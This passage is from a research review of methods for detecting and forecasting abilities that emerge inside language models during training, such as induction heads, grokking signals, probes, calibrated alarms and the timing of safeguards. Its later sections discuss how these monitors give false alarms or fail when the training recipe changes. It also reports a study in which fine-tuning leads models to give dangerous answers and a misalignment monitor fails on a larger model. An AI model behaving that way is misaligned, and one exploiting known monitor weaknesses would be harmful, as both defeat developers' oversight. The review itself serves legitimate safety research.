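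Suppose a text introduces a Dr Quillfeather, whose name splits into the tokens "Quill" and "feather". The previous-token head marks "feather" as following "Quill". The induction head needs this mark to find "feather" and copy it when "Quill" appears again. This can work even if the name never occurred in the training text.

This is a simple form of in-context learning, using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was under 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change made a visible bump in the total loss.

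To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could access the previous token directly, without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models became good at in-context learning, which they normally never do, and deeper models became good at it earlier. In small attention-only models, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

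Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their largest models, but *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar tests on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Disabling the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance on an artificial prediction task and made the largest do much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

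This is strong evidence that a known mechanism produces a broad ability, but watching for the induction heads would have given no warning, because they and the ability arrived together. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints, so a short lead time could have gone unnoticed. The previous-token head is a more promising precursor, since the circuit can't work without it. The training setup may also predict when induction heads arrive. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that their arrival time in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the text length.

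*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the moment an ability appears in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten random starting points. On tasks such as repeating a sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart. The relevant attention patterns changed in the same interval.

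They then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of what the task required must have been largely in place already. The test can reveal this hidden progress, but it can't give advance warning because it needs attention patterns from a model that already has the ability. The ability also appeared at different times depending on the random start, and some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the sequence.

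### Breakthroughs that the total loss conceals

Few abilities matter often enough to make a bump in the total loss, as induction heads do. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that similar breakthroughs happen throughout training but disappear in the average. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and also by the direction in which training moves the weights. Between two checkpoints,

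change in loss on an example ≈ Σ (slope of its loss along direction b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

where the sum runs over all the chosen directions b, and a small correction accounts for curvature. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training. For example, the loss on one token might fall by 0.02 because movement along one direction lowered it by 0.05 and movement along another raised it by 0.03. The token's own loss curve shows only the 0.02. POLCA then groups tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

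Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. They trained it for 10,000 steps, tracked its loss on 5,000 answer digits, and added a new direction every 200 steps. They wanted to see whether the method would find the skill of carrying a 1 without their specifying it in advance. The table shows the share of carries in the purest group each method found, and the share of groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

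| How the loss was split | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By token only | 51% | 0% |
| By token and single weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

POLCA found the carries almost perfectly, while the tokens' ordinary loss curves separated them poorly. But the 35.5% depends heavily on the choice of directions, so it is not a natural count of breakthroughs. Random directions worked nearly as well for finding the carries but showed hardly any late breakthroughs.

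The method also worked on a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the loss overall, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the model got better at phrases that rename a noun ("my brother, a doctor") while getting worse at similar-looking items in lists, and the reverse also happened. These opposite changes partly cancel in the total loss.

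These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many abrupt changes, but they do not show that the changes come before an ability. POLCA can also be applied only after training, because it keeps only directions that had lowered the loss by the end. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles to using it on larger models are its need for frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

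### A collapse before hard abilities

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) directly tests whether internal changes come before abilities. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, each with three levels of difficulty: copying, reversing, comparing, sorting, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Billa counted a model as having an ability once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

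The main internal measure was RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's activations really use. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the model, collected the final layer's activations in a matrix, and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With pᵢ as the share of direction i in the total, σᵢ / Σσⱼ,

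RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the activations extend equally along four directions, each direction's share is 0.25 and RankMe is 4. If one direction's share is 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, RankMe is about 1.2.

For every task and model size, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. On modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every model size, which makes sense because two coordinates, a sine and a cosine, are enough to place a number on a circle.

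The models took thousands of steps to learn the hard tasks, which were addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Billa repeated the training with three random starts, and RankMe reached its low point before the model learned the task in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random start. Larger models learned the easy tasks during the collapse, so for those tasks the low point did not come first.

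The collapse comes at about the same time for every task, as the table shows for the model with 1.8 million parameters. Anything a model learns late must therefore come after the collapse, which makes the 54 out of 54 result less impressive than it sounds.

| Task | Step at which the model acquired it |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 3,100 |
| Modular arithmetic, medium | 5,100 |
| One-digit times two-digit multiplication | 5,400 |
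| Three-digit addition | 10,500 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 54,000 |

The same early collapse would have given about 2,000 steps of warning for the first task and more than 53,000 for the last. Billa also looked for the low point only in the first 10,000 steps, so any ability acquired later automatically counted as a success. RankMe didn't predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

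Billa concludes that RankMe indicates whether an ability is coming but not when. Even the first part is doubtful, because the smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, although its activations on multiplication collapsed too.

Billa then applied RankMe to Pythia models trained on ordinary text and found no gap on seven standard tests, which were easy for the larger models. Billa screened seven more tests and found one, logical deduction, that Pythia-2.8B learned late. This task requires several steps of reasoning to put things in order. RankMe on this task was lowest at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000, and rose to 24% by step 50,000 and 50% by the end of training at step 143,000.

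Billa puts the gap at about 49,000 steps, which matches the distance from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy. The gap would be about 142,000 steps if measured to 50% accuracy, the threshold for the other tasks. The smaller Pythia-410M collapsed at the same step to nearly the same level, but this was a false alarm because its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

### Measures that move with the ability or after it

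Billa compared RankMe with four other measures on the smallest model. One was the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the loss determines a network's weights. If the loss rises in a bowl shape when any of 100 weights changes, and changing the other weights has no effect, the coefficient is 50, half the number of weights that matter. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, one where fewer weights have to be right.

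The coefficient showed no distinct change before abilities appeared. Billa describes it both as rising together with accuracy on modular arithmetic and as peaking around step 400 and then declining steadily, but neither pattern would have provided a warning. According to Billa, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) also found that the coefficient changed at the same time as behaviour in a small language model.

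Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, offer a reason. In the simple networks they analyse, memorised solutions have a higher coefficient than general ones, so the coefficient can be used to rank them. The timing of the network's move from one to the other depends on the training process.

Other measures change only after the ability has appeared. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the table of weights that turns each token into a list of numbers. Effective rank is calculated in much the same way as RankMe. In small networks learning addition and multiplication modulo 59, the embedding finished compressing a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps after the network generalised, and never less than 10,000 steps after. In the networks that grokked fastest at addition,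 the effective rank was still about 50 when they generalised and later fell to about 7.

The order of internal changes and abilities depends partly on the architecture. In a small transformer that Truong trained, 87% of the compression was complete by the time of grokking. When Truong added LayerNorm, a common component that rescales activations, that share fell to 25%. Truong ran this comparison only a few times, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a monitor calibrated on one design could signal much later on another.

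Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found a shorter lag in a one-layer transformer. The effective rank of one of its weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after grokking, whether grokking came at step 6,500 or step 21,000. To test whether compression helps cause grokking, they also limited the rank of some weights from the start. This never made grokking come earlier on average, and limiting the embedding prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. Compression therefore seems to be a consequence of the general solution.

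Neither result contradicts Billa's, because Billa measured an early collapse in activations, whereas Truong measured a late compression of weights, as did Mehendale and Chopra. But the two results show that "the representation gets simpler" is too vague to use as a warning.

Some internal measures change before an ability appears. Truong cites one based on Fourier analysis that reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested another Fourier measure that rose before grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked. An early change is useful for forecasting only if it doesn't also occur when no ability follows, and few studies include the failed runs needed to check this.

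### Can the model use what a probe finds?

Probes seem to give more direct evidence, because they test for the answer itself. The main objection is that a probe is itself trained, so it may pick up information the model never uses or do part of the computation. Billa's probes scored well on comparing numbers even when the model's weights were still random.

For all eight tasks, Billa found checkpoints where a probe could read the right output token from the model's activations although the model could not yet do the task. The table gives the smallest model's medium-difficulty results at the last checkpoint before it acquired each ability. Billa scored the model on whole answers but the probe on single tokens, so the last column converts the probe's score to whole answers, assuming that its errors are independent.

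| Task | Model, whole answers | Probe, single tokens | Probe, whole answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% | 35% |
| Reversing five digits | 2% | 83% | 39% |
| Modular arithmetic | 46% | 79% | 62–79% |
| Two-digit addition | 43% | 75% | 42–56% |
| One-digit times two-digit multiplication | 44% | 76% | 44–58% |

The gap is large for copying and reversing, which the model learned within 700 steps anyway, but there is little or no gap for addition and multiplication. The comparison puts the probes at a slight disadvantage, because the model was about to reach 50% on these tasks and the gap may have been wider earlier. Even so, most of the difference between 43% and 75% comes from counting in two different ways.

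Lam-Muir's August 2026 study, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used stricter controls. Lam-Muir examined a recurrent-depth model with 30 million parameters, which passes its activations through the same four layers several times before answering. The model had to follow chains of relations in an artificial world, such as "the teacher of the neighbour of Ann". Lam-Muir trained one version on questions written in symbols and another on English-like sentences.

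On questions that the English version could not yet answer, a probe picked the right answer out of 40 possibilities 5.6% of the time. With an untrained model it scored 2.5%, the same as chance, but a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 4.8%. The probe did better on the symbolic version, scoring 10.2% against a baseline of 4.6%. So some information about the answer was present before the model could answer correctly, but it was weak, and Lam-Muir stresses that a probe's ability to read this information doesn't mean the model uses it.

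The same study has a possible example of hidden progress. The English version needed 13,055 epochs to master questions with three relations, and then only eight more to master questions with four. While it was learning the three-relation questions, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-relation questions right. Perhaps it was developing internal mechanisms that it later reused, but Lam-Muir points out that scores alone can't show this.

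Lam-Muir found that tracking the probe's accuracy over those 13,055 epochs would not show whether the model's internal information improved, because the probe used only questions the model still got wrong. Each question left the set once the model learned it, so a rising curve could mean better internal information or just a different mix of questions. Anyone who monitors a model with probes could confuse the two unless they keep the same questions throughout or explicitly model how questions leave the set.

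One way to meet the objection is to replace the probe with part of the model itself. A language model's last step, the readout, uses a table of weights to turn the final activations into a score for every possible next token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B on the words "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint's own readout scored "is" above "are", but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same activations, scored "are" higher. The early activations already held the information needed to choose the correct verb, in a form that the finished model's readout could use.

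He and colleagues also showed that part of the delay comes from the readout's learning rate, which sets how fast it changes. They trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in this rate. With a faster readout, the gap between what the activations held and what the model expressed closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in grokking, where the earlier layers improve gradually while the readout still favours the training examples. This lead time depends on a training setting, so a company could shorten it without meaning to.

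Researchers can answer the objection for finished models with ablation, which means disabling part of a network. If removing a piece of information ruins the answers, the model was using it. Induction heads and the carry bits in Naidu and colleagues' addition networks both pass this test. But ablation can't be used this way before the ability appears, because there is no performance to lose. Researchers would have to disable the suspected precursor early, continue training, and see whether the ability is delayed or never appears.

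Billa tried something close to this by freezing one layer of the smallest model during the collapse. With one random start, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another random start, both delayed it. Billa concludes that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence. For now, the transplanted attention patterns of Baherwani and colleagues are better evidence that a language model lacked an ability because it lacked a particular internal change.

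### How far these models are from the frontier

The largest model in Billa's study, Pythia-2.8B, has one twenty-fifth as many parameters as Chinchilla, a 2022 model. He et al. studied models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but only for simple features such as whether a subject is singular or plural. The evidence for a long lead time in a real language model therefore comes from one task in one model.

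*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that they acquired skills in much the same order, even across families trained on different data. Tasks with similar internal representations also had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curve for a task that combined simpler ones without testing the models on it. That could help a company notice that a model is gaining skills earlier than expected, at least when the company already tracks the simpler skills involved.

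Many of the clearest internal changes also come very early. Induction heads form in the first 1% to 2% of a large model's training, Pythia's readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1%, and the collapse in RankMe on Pythia is over by 0.7%. The abilities that worry people would presumably arrive long after the network's basic parts had formed, so a signal that works while a model learns grammar may not work when it learns to find security flaws.

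None of these studies followed a model through reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent growth in ability. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token of text that someone else wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts and often gets feedback only on whether a whole attempt succeeded. Its training data therefore change as it does. An internal measure that changes early in pretraining might behave differently in reinforcement learning because of these differences.

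## Can internal signals give timed warnings with known error rates?

The early collapse in activations that Billa found came before hard abilities but did not indicate when they would appear. Anyone watching for progress hidden inside a network needs a rough date and needs to know how often the warning will be wrong. Few researchers have tested whether their signals can provide both.

### How to score a warning

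Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out a fairly strict method for giving timed warnings. A forecaster follows one training run, sees only what has happened so far, and may raise one alarm. The ability counts as having arrived when a chosen score first passes a fixed level. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to that moment. An alarm raised afterwards has no lead time, and raising no alarm counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the forecaster raises an alarm, so researchers need such runs to measure it.

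A good signal should also appear earlier in the runs that gain the ability earlier. Rank correlation measures how well the order in which the signal appears across runs matches the order in which the ability does. The table shows three invented signals in four runs.

| Run | Ability arrives (step) | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,950 | 200 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,950 | 400 |
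| 3 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 6,950 | 100 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 7,950 | 300 |

Signals A and B both have a rank correlation of 1, but A gives 1,000 steps of warning and B gives only 50, so B merely detects the ability as it arrives. Signal C has by far the longest lead, but its rank correlation is 0, so it doesn't help predict when the ability will arrive.

A forecast should come with a calibrated interval, a range that contains the true arrival time at a stated rate. Howe uses half of the runs to make the range just wide enough to cover the forecast errors 90% of the time, then uses the other half to check whether it achieves that rate.

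### Long leads that say little about timing

Much of the work on early warnings uses small networks that grok. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows that in these networks a long lead is weak evidence that a signal predicts grokking. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network had memorised its training examples first, so the end of memorisation would also pass as an early warning. Sivasankar's own signal, agreement among neurons on one mathematical pattern, usually came before grokking too, but the rank correlation between their timings was only 0.18.

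In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the signal and grokking varied more from run to run than the grokking time itself. Adding the typical gap to the time of the signal would therefore have predicted grokking less accurately than always guessing the average grokking time. Sivasankar has withdrawn the predictive claims made in an earlier version of the paper.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports a signal with stronger evidence that it helps cause grokking. Xu takes one training step on each of two batches of examples, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. This difference rose before grokking in almost every run on two language-like tasks. Adding disturbances meant to increase the difference sped up grokking by about a third on one task and about half on the other, although too large a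 disturbance on the first task prevented grokking.

The table shows the timing for three of Xu's runs on a task of counting open brackets. The runs differed only in their random start.

| Signal rises (step) | Network groks (step) | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 | 23,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 | 15,500 |

The earliest signal came in the slowest run. Xu also fits a formula relating lead time to grokking time, with an R² of 0.99 on the other task. But lead time is grokking time minus alarm time, so when the alarm comes very early, lead time nearly equals grokking time and the formula will fit well whatever the signal is. A companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports that the signal also grows in runs that never generalise.

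Other signals have similar gaps. *ILDR* (2026) uses the distance between a network's representations of different answers, relative to the spread within each answer, and reports leads of 9% to 73% of the training budget. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) describes a measure that had passed its critical value about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved. Yang reports that a network can stay in that state for a very long time, and that in three runs without weight decay it never generalised.

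Some researchers try to predict whether an ability will appear, but not when. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps. They varied the learning rate and weight decay, and found that the settings with the most telling oscillations resembled those under which the network had generalised by step 10,000. This could help researchers stop hopeless runs early, but it doesn't predict when a network will generalise. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived warnings from the spectrum of a matrix that describes the network's state, and tested them on four kinds of sudden transition. According to Howe, they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates.

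Howe says the same of all earlier work, which isn't quite right. Two months before, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) had reported the two together in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities that a network gave to correct answers and raised an alarm when a simple linear model could no longer describe how these were changing. On 17 new runs, the signal was good at telling the five that grokked from the 12 that did not. A randomly chosen run that grokked had a higher score than a randomly chosen run that did not about 93% of the time, but the alarms themselves performed much less well.

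| Alarm when the linear model's error reaches | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

A more sensitive alarm comes earlier but is wrong more often, so a lead time is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. Even the middle rule is fragile, since it detected none of the runs that grokked in another group with different random starts.

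### A forecast made before training starts

For induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, there is a way to forecast without looking inside the network at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads form after roughly

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens, where B is the number of texts in each training update and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives 170 million tokens, or about 1,300 updates. Model size made no significant difference. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and actual token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

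A correlation this high over such a huge range still allows sizeable errors. The public Pythia models train on batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, so the formula predicts that induction will appear after about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe examined five of these models and found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at the next checkpoint, around 2.1 billion.

Aoyama and colleagues' results also help predict whether the heads will form. They trained 60 small models on text with controlled amounts of repetition. When one token in ten repeated an earlier one, the heads formed if the same token followed it as before at least 30% of the time, but not if this happened only 10% or 20% of the time.

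The formula can give a warning before the first training step, which is earlier than any internal signal can. But it makes the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it cannot distinguish a slow run from a fast one. Howe tried to forecast the remaining difference between such runs.

### Howe's thirty runs

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which sequences often repeat. The models had identical settings but different random starts. Howe counted a model as able to copy once repeating a random sequence improved its prediction of that sequence by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. The models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

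Howe used the previous-token head, the other half of the induction circuit, as the precursor. The alarm was set to trigger when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. Howe compared this alarm with one based on training loss.

| Signal | Rank correlation with arrival | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

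These are signals A and B from the invented example. Howe chose the best loss threshold with hindsight, which favoured the loss in the comparison, but in at least one run the loss alarm still came 25 steps after the ability appeared. The previous-token head gave a lead of about 15%, and its shortest lead was 825 steps. The model's first slight improvements at copying did not help predict the timing (rank correlation −0.03).

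Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, and the internal signal was not the best on that measure. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and explains why lead time must also be reported.

Howe predicted that the ability would arrive 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150. Howe set this interval using 15 of the runs, and it contained the arrival time in all of the other 15. Howe then ran two blind tests, publishing the exact rule before training any of the new models. Ten wider models, trained on less repetitive text, all acquired the ability within the predicted interval, as did nine out of ten models trained on a new artificial language.

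### Runs in which the ability cannot form

To measure false alarms, Howe made 15 runs in which induction could not develop. Ten used the same language with all repetition removed, so copying would not help the model predict the text. The other five used models with one layer, too few for this kind of induction circuit. None of the 15 set off the alarm, and neither did the six blocked runs in the blind tests.

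Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms. They didn't form, because each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so the model could predict the next token from the current one alone. The test was too easy because it lacked this expected source of false alarms.

So Howe designed a language to make the rule fail. Each token also depended on the one before it, so a previous-token head would help a model predict the next token whether or not the model ever learned to copy. Howe again trained ten models that could not develop induction. All ten set off the alarm, some as early as step 650. The simple signal had detected only the previous-token head, which is one part of the induction circuit but had another use in this language.

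The repaired alarm combines two signals, going off only when the previous-token head has formed and the model shows some early improvement at copying at the same check. It gave no false alarms on the ten blocked runs in the new language or the ten runs without repetition in the old one. It perfectly ranked the ten runs where the ability arrived, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The combined signal, however, depends partly on behaviour. By the time it triggers, a sensitive enough behavioural test already shows a change. The internal part makes it possible to interpret that change, which on its own gave little information about timing in the original runs. The combined signal would not work for an ability that shows no early improvement in behaviour.

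### The rule for timing

Howe then tried to find out why the delay was 975 steps, and found that it depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast of 975 steps, give or take 150, would have failed badly in those runs. It had passed the blind tests because the changes made in those tests happened not to affect how fast the models learned.

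What stayed roughly the same was the proportion. Across 80 runs, covering both kinds of language and all the settings tried, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time it took the ability to arrive. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the rule

arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. If the combined signal goes off at step 6,000, the ability should arrive near step 7,140, and between steps 6,660 and 8,160. The forecaster has somewhere between 660 and 2,160 steps of notice.

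Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so Howe tested it separately by fixing the interval in advance and training five more models at a new learning rate, using the simple signal. All five acquired the ability within the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step. Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84%, or whether it holds for other abilities. Howe guesses that the skills a model is learning compete for the same training updates.

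The 1,500-step interval in this example is wide. Across the original 30 runs, the ability arrived within a range of 1,750 steps, so someone who had seen those runs could have given an interval almost as narrow without using any signal. The proportional rule is more useful for new settings with no earlier runs to go by.

The number of tests is also small. A rule whose interval held only 55% of the time would still pass all five tests about one time in twenty. Howe reports no false alarms from the properly composed signal in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. If a company watched for 50 abilities and five were really on the way, a 9% rate would produce about four false alarms from the other 45, nearly as many as the correct warnings.

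### Alarms that stopped working when the recipe changed

Before turning to language models, Howe tried many signals on 466 grokking runs, and several failures there affect how much any alarm can be trusted. The best alarm on ordinary runs combined several measurements and gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure.

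Howe then tested the alarm on runs with a changed training recipe, and it failed. One of its measurements was the overall size of the network's weights, which had helped rule out false alarms in ordinary runs. The new recipe held the weights at a size at which ordinary networks never generalise, so the alarm misclassified runs that would generalise as runs that never would. An alarm based on weight size alone had a median lead of zero. A single probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms when blocked runs looked similar to successful ones.

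A company that changes its training methods with every model faces a trade-off, because the extra measurements that make an alarm reliable under one recipe can make it useless under the next. Howe avoided this in one case by using earlier research on how weight size affects grokking to set the acceptable range, instead of fitting the range to past runs. That alarm still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the new recipe, but designing it required knowing the mechanism.

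The paper lists other failures:

- On one set of arithmetic tasks, no alarm could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that were blocked from generalising showed more signs of progress than networks that were about to succeed.
- Thresholds fitted on arithmetic did not work on images, or the reverse.
- A signal that needed no labelled answers appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test, it turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's changes to the training, and it raised false alarms on new blocked runs.

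Without the follow-up, the last of these would have looked like the best result in the paper.

### How far this is from a frontier model

Induction is unusually easy to forecast because researchers worked out its circuit years ago, so Howe knew which part to watch. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model finds security flaws or plans a long project. Howe's method can score a proposed precursor of such an ability, but researchers would have to find the precursor some other way.

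The models are also tiny, and Howe trained all of them on one consumer graphics card. In three families of public language models, the previous-token head also appears before the ability, which suggests that the order isn't peculiar to the artificial languages. But the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing rule. In OLMo-2, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens, and the next sign of the ability is at 21 billion. All five Pythia models acquired induction at the same checkpoint, which would be expected if the training settings largely determine when it appears, so they can't show whether the signal distinguishes fast runs from slow ones.

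Howe is the sole author of this work and designed the languages, the alarms and the tests. Howe recorded each prediction in a public code repository before collecting the data, and reported many that failed, which makes the results more believable. Someone else still needs to repeat the experiments, preferably with a different ability.

The hardest problem is that a company trains each of its largest models once. Howe needed dozens of runs to set the intervals, and dozens more in which the ability could not form. Howe suggests that companies create these blocked runs by removing the training data an ability depends on. This is easy when the ability is repetition in an artificial language. Blocking hacking would presumably require removing much of the computer code, which would change so much else about the model that the absence of a warning signal would prove little.

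A company could calibrate an alarm on many small models and apply it to the large one, if the calibration carried over. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for a harmful tendency rather than an ability. Fine-tuning a model on narrow material such as bad medical advice can make it give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers tracked how the model's activations changed along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and used those changes to predict how often the model would misbehave.

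On four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much larger than Howe's, the alarm missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. These error rates are excellent, but the alarm gave little advance notice. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before the change in behaviour four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times, so the median lead was zero. It could still save a company the cost of testing every checkpoint.

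When Nghiem and colleagues applied the alarm to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it, the version of the alarm that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on that model's own fine-tuning runs cut the misses to 16.4%. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat for this purpose, but a company can't rerun the pretraining of its largest model a dozen times to set the threshold.

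## What decision-makers would need in order to see abilities forming

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. The company needs a warning when an ability is hidden inside a network. Governments need one too if the ability is known only inside the company, and they depend on the company to pass the warning on or let outsiders in to look.

### How early a warning has to come

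Suppose a safeguard takes three months to build, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. While the company builds it, a horizon of 27 hours grows to

27 × 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 48 hours

So if the safeguard has to be ready for models with a 48-hour horizon, work on it must start when models reach 27 hours, which the best public models already have.

Even that assumes someone notices on the day a model reaches 27 hours. In practice, a model may pass that level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If I is the time between tests, A the time to run and analyse them, B the time to build the safeguard and d the doubling time, the company needs a safety margin of

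margin = 2^((I + A + B)/d)

and should start building once a model tests at the danger level divided by this margin. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, puts the time for automated comparisons with earlier models at days, and for closer tests of models near a threshold at up to a couple of weeks. The table assumes half a month for testing, three months for building and a danger level of 48 hours.

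| Time between tests | Safety margin | Start building at |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.1 times | 23 hours |
| One month | 2.4 times | 20 hours |
| Three months | 3.5 times | 14 hours |
| Six months | 6.2 times | 8 hours |

Monthly tests are much better than six-monthly ones, but weekly tests add little, because with monthly tests most of the delay already comes from building the safeguard. If the company did most of that work in advance and needed only one more month to finish, it could test monthly and wait until 30 hours. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers do something like this by putting in place safeguards that should be sufficient whatever the test results.

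These margins are minimums. METR's choice of tasks can shift a horizon by a factor of two, so a company that wants to allow for this has to double its margin. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the margin for monthly tests would rise from 2.4 to 5.7. For outsiders who get each model two months late, monthly tests give no more notice than the company would get from testing every three months.

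The formula doesn't work for an ability with no trend to extrapolate. The warning would then have to come from inside the network, and it would probably be short. In Howe's small models, the alarm came about 84% of the way through the time the ability took to arrive. If the same ratio held in a 90-day training run, the alarm for an ability that arrived on the last day would come about 14 days earlier. That isn't enough time to build a safeguard that takes three months, but a company that had agreed on the steps beforehand could pause the run, restrict access to the model and test it more closely.

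### Comparing the instruments

Six instruments could help detect an ability while it forms.

| Instrument | What it detects | Cost | Access it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Better prediction overall | Very low | The pretrained model and an agreed text | Misses rare abilities and gains from post-training |
| Finer-grained task scores | Partial progress on a known task | Days of testing | The model's answers, ideally with token probabilities | Needs a test for the ability; progress on parts may not predict the whole |
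| Tests after fine-tuning | Abilities that a little more training would bring out | A short training run per ability | The model's parameters, or a company willing to run the test | May teach a new skill; a negative result proves little |
| Internal monitors on checkpoints | Precursors of a known mechanism | Low to run, high to calibrate | Checkpoints and activations | False alarms; may fail when the training recipe changes |
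| Small runs with the ability blocked | How often a monitor raises false alarms | Dozens of small training runs | Training code and data | May not carry over to large models; blocking can remove other skills too |
| Records of internal use | What unreleased models change in a company's work | Months of staff time | Internal data and interviews | Late; depends on the company's own definitions |

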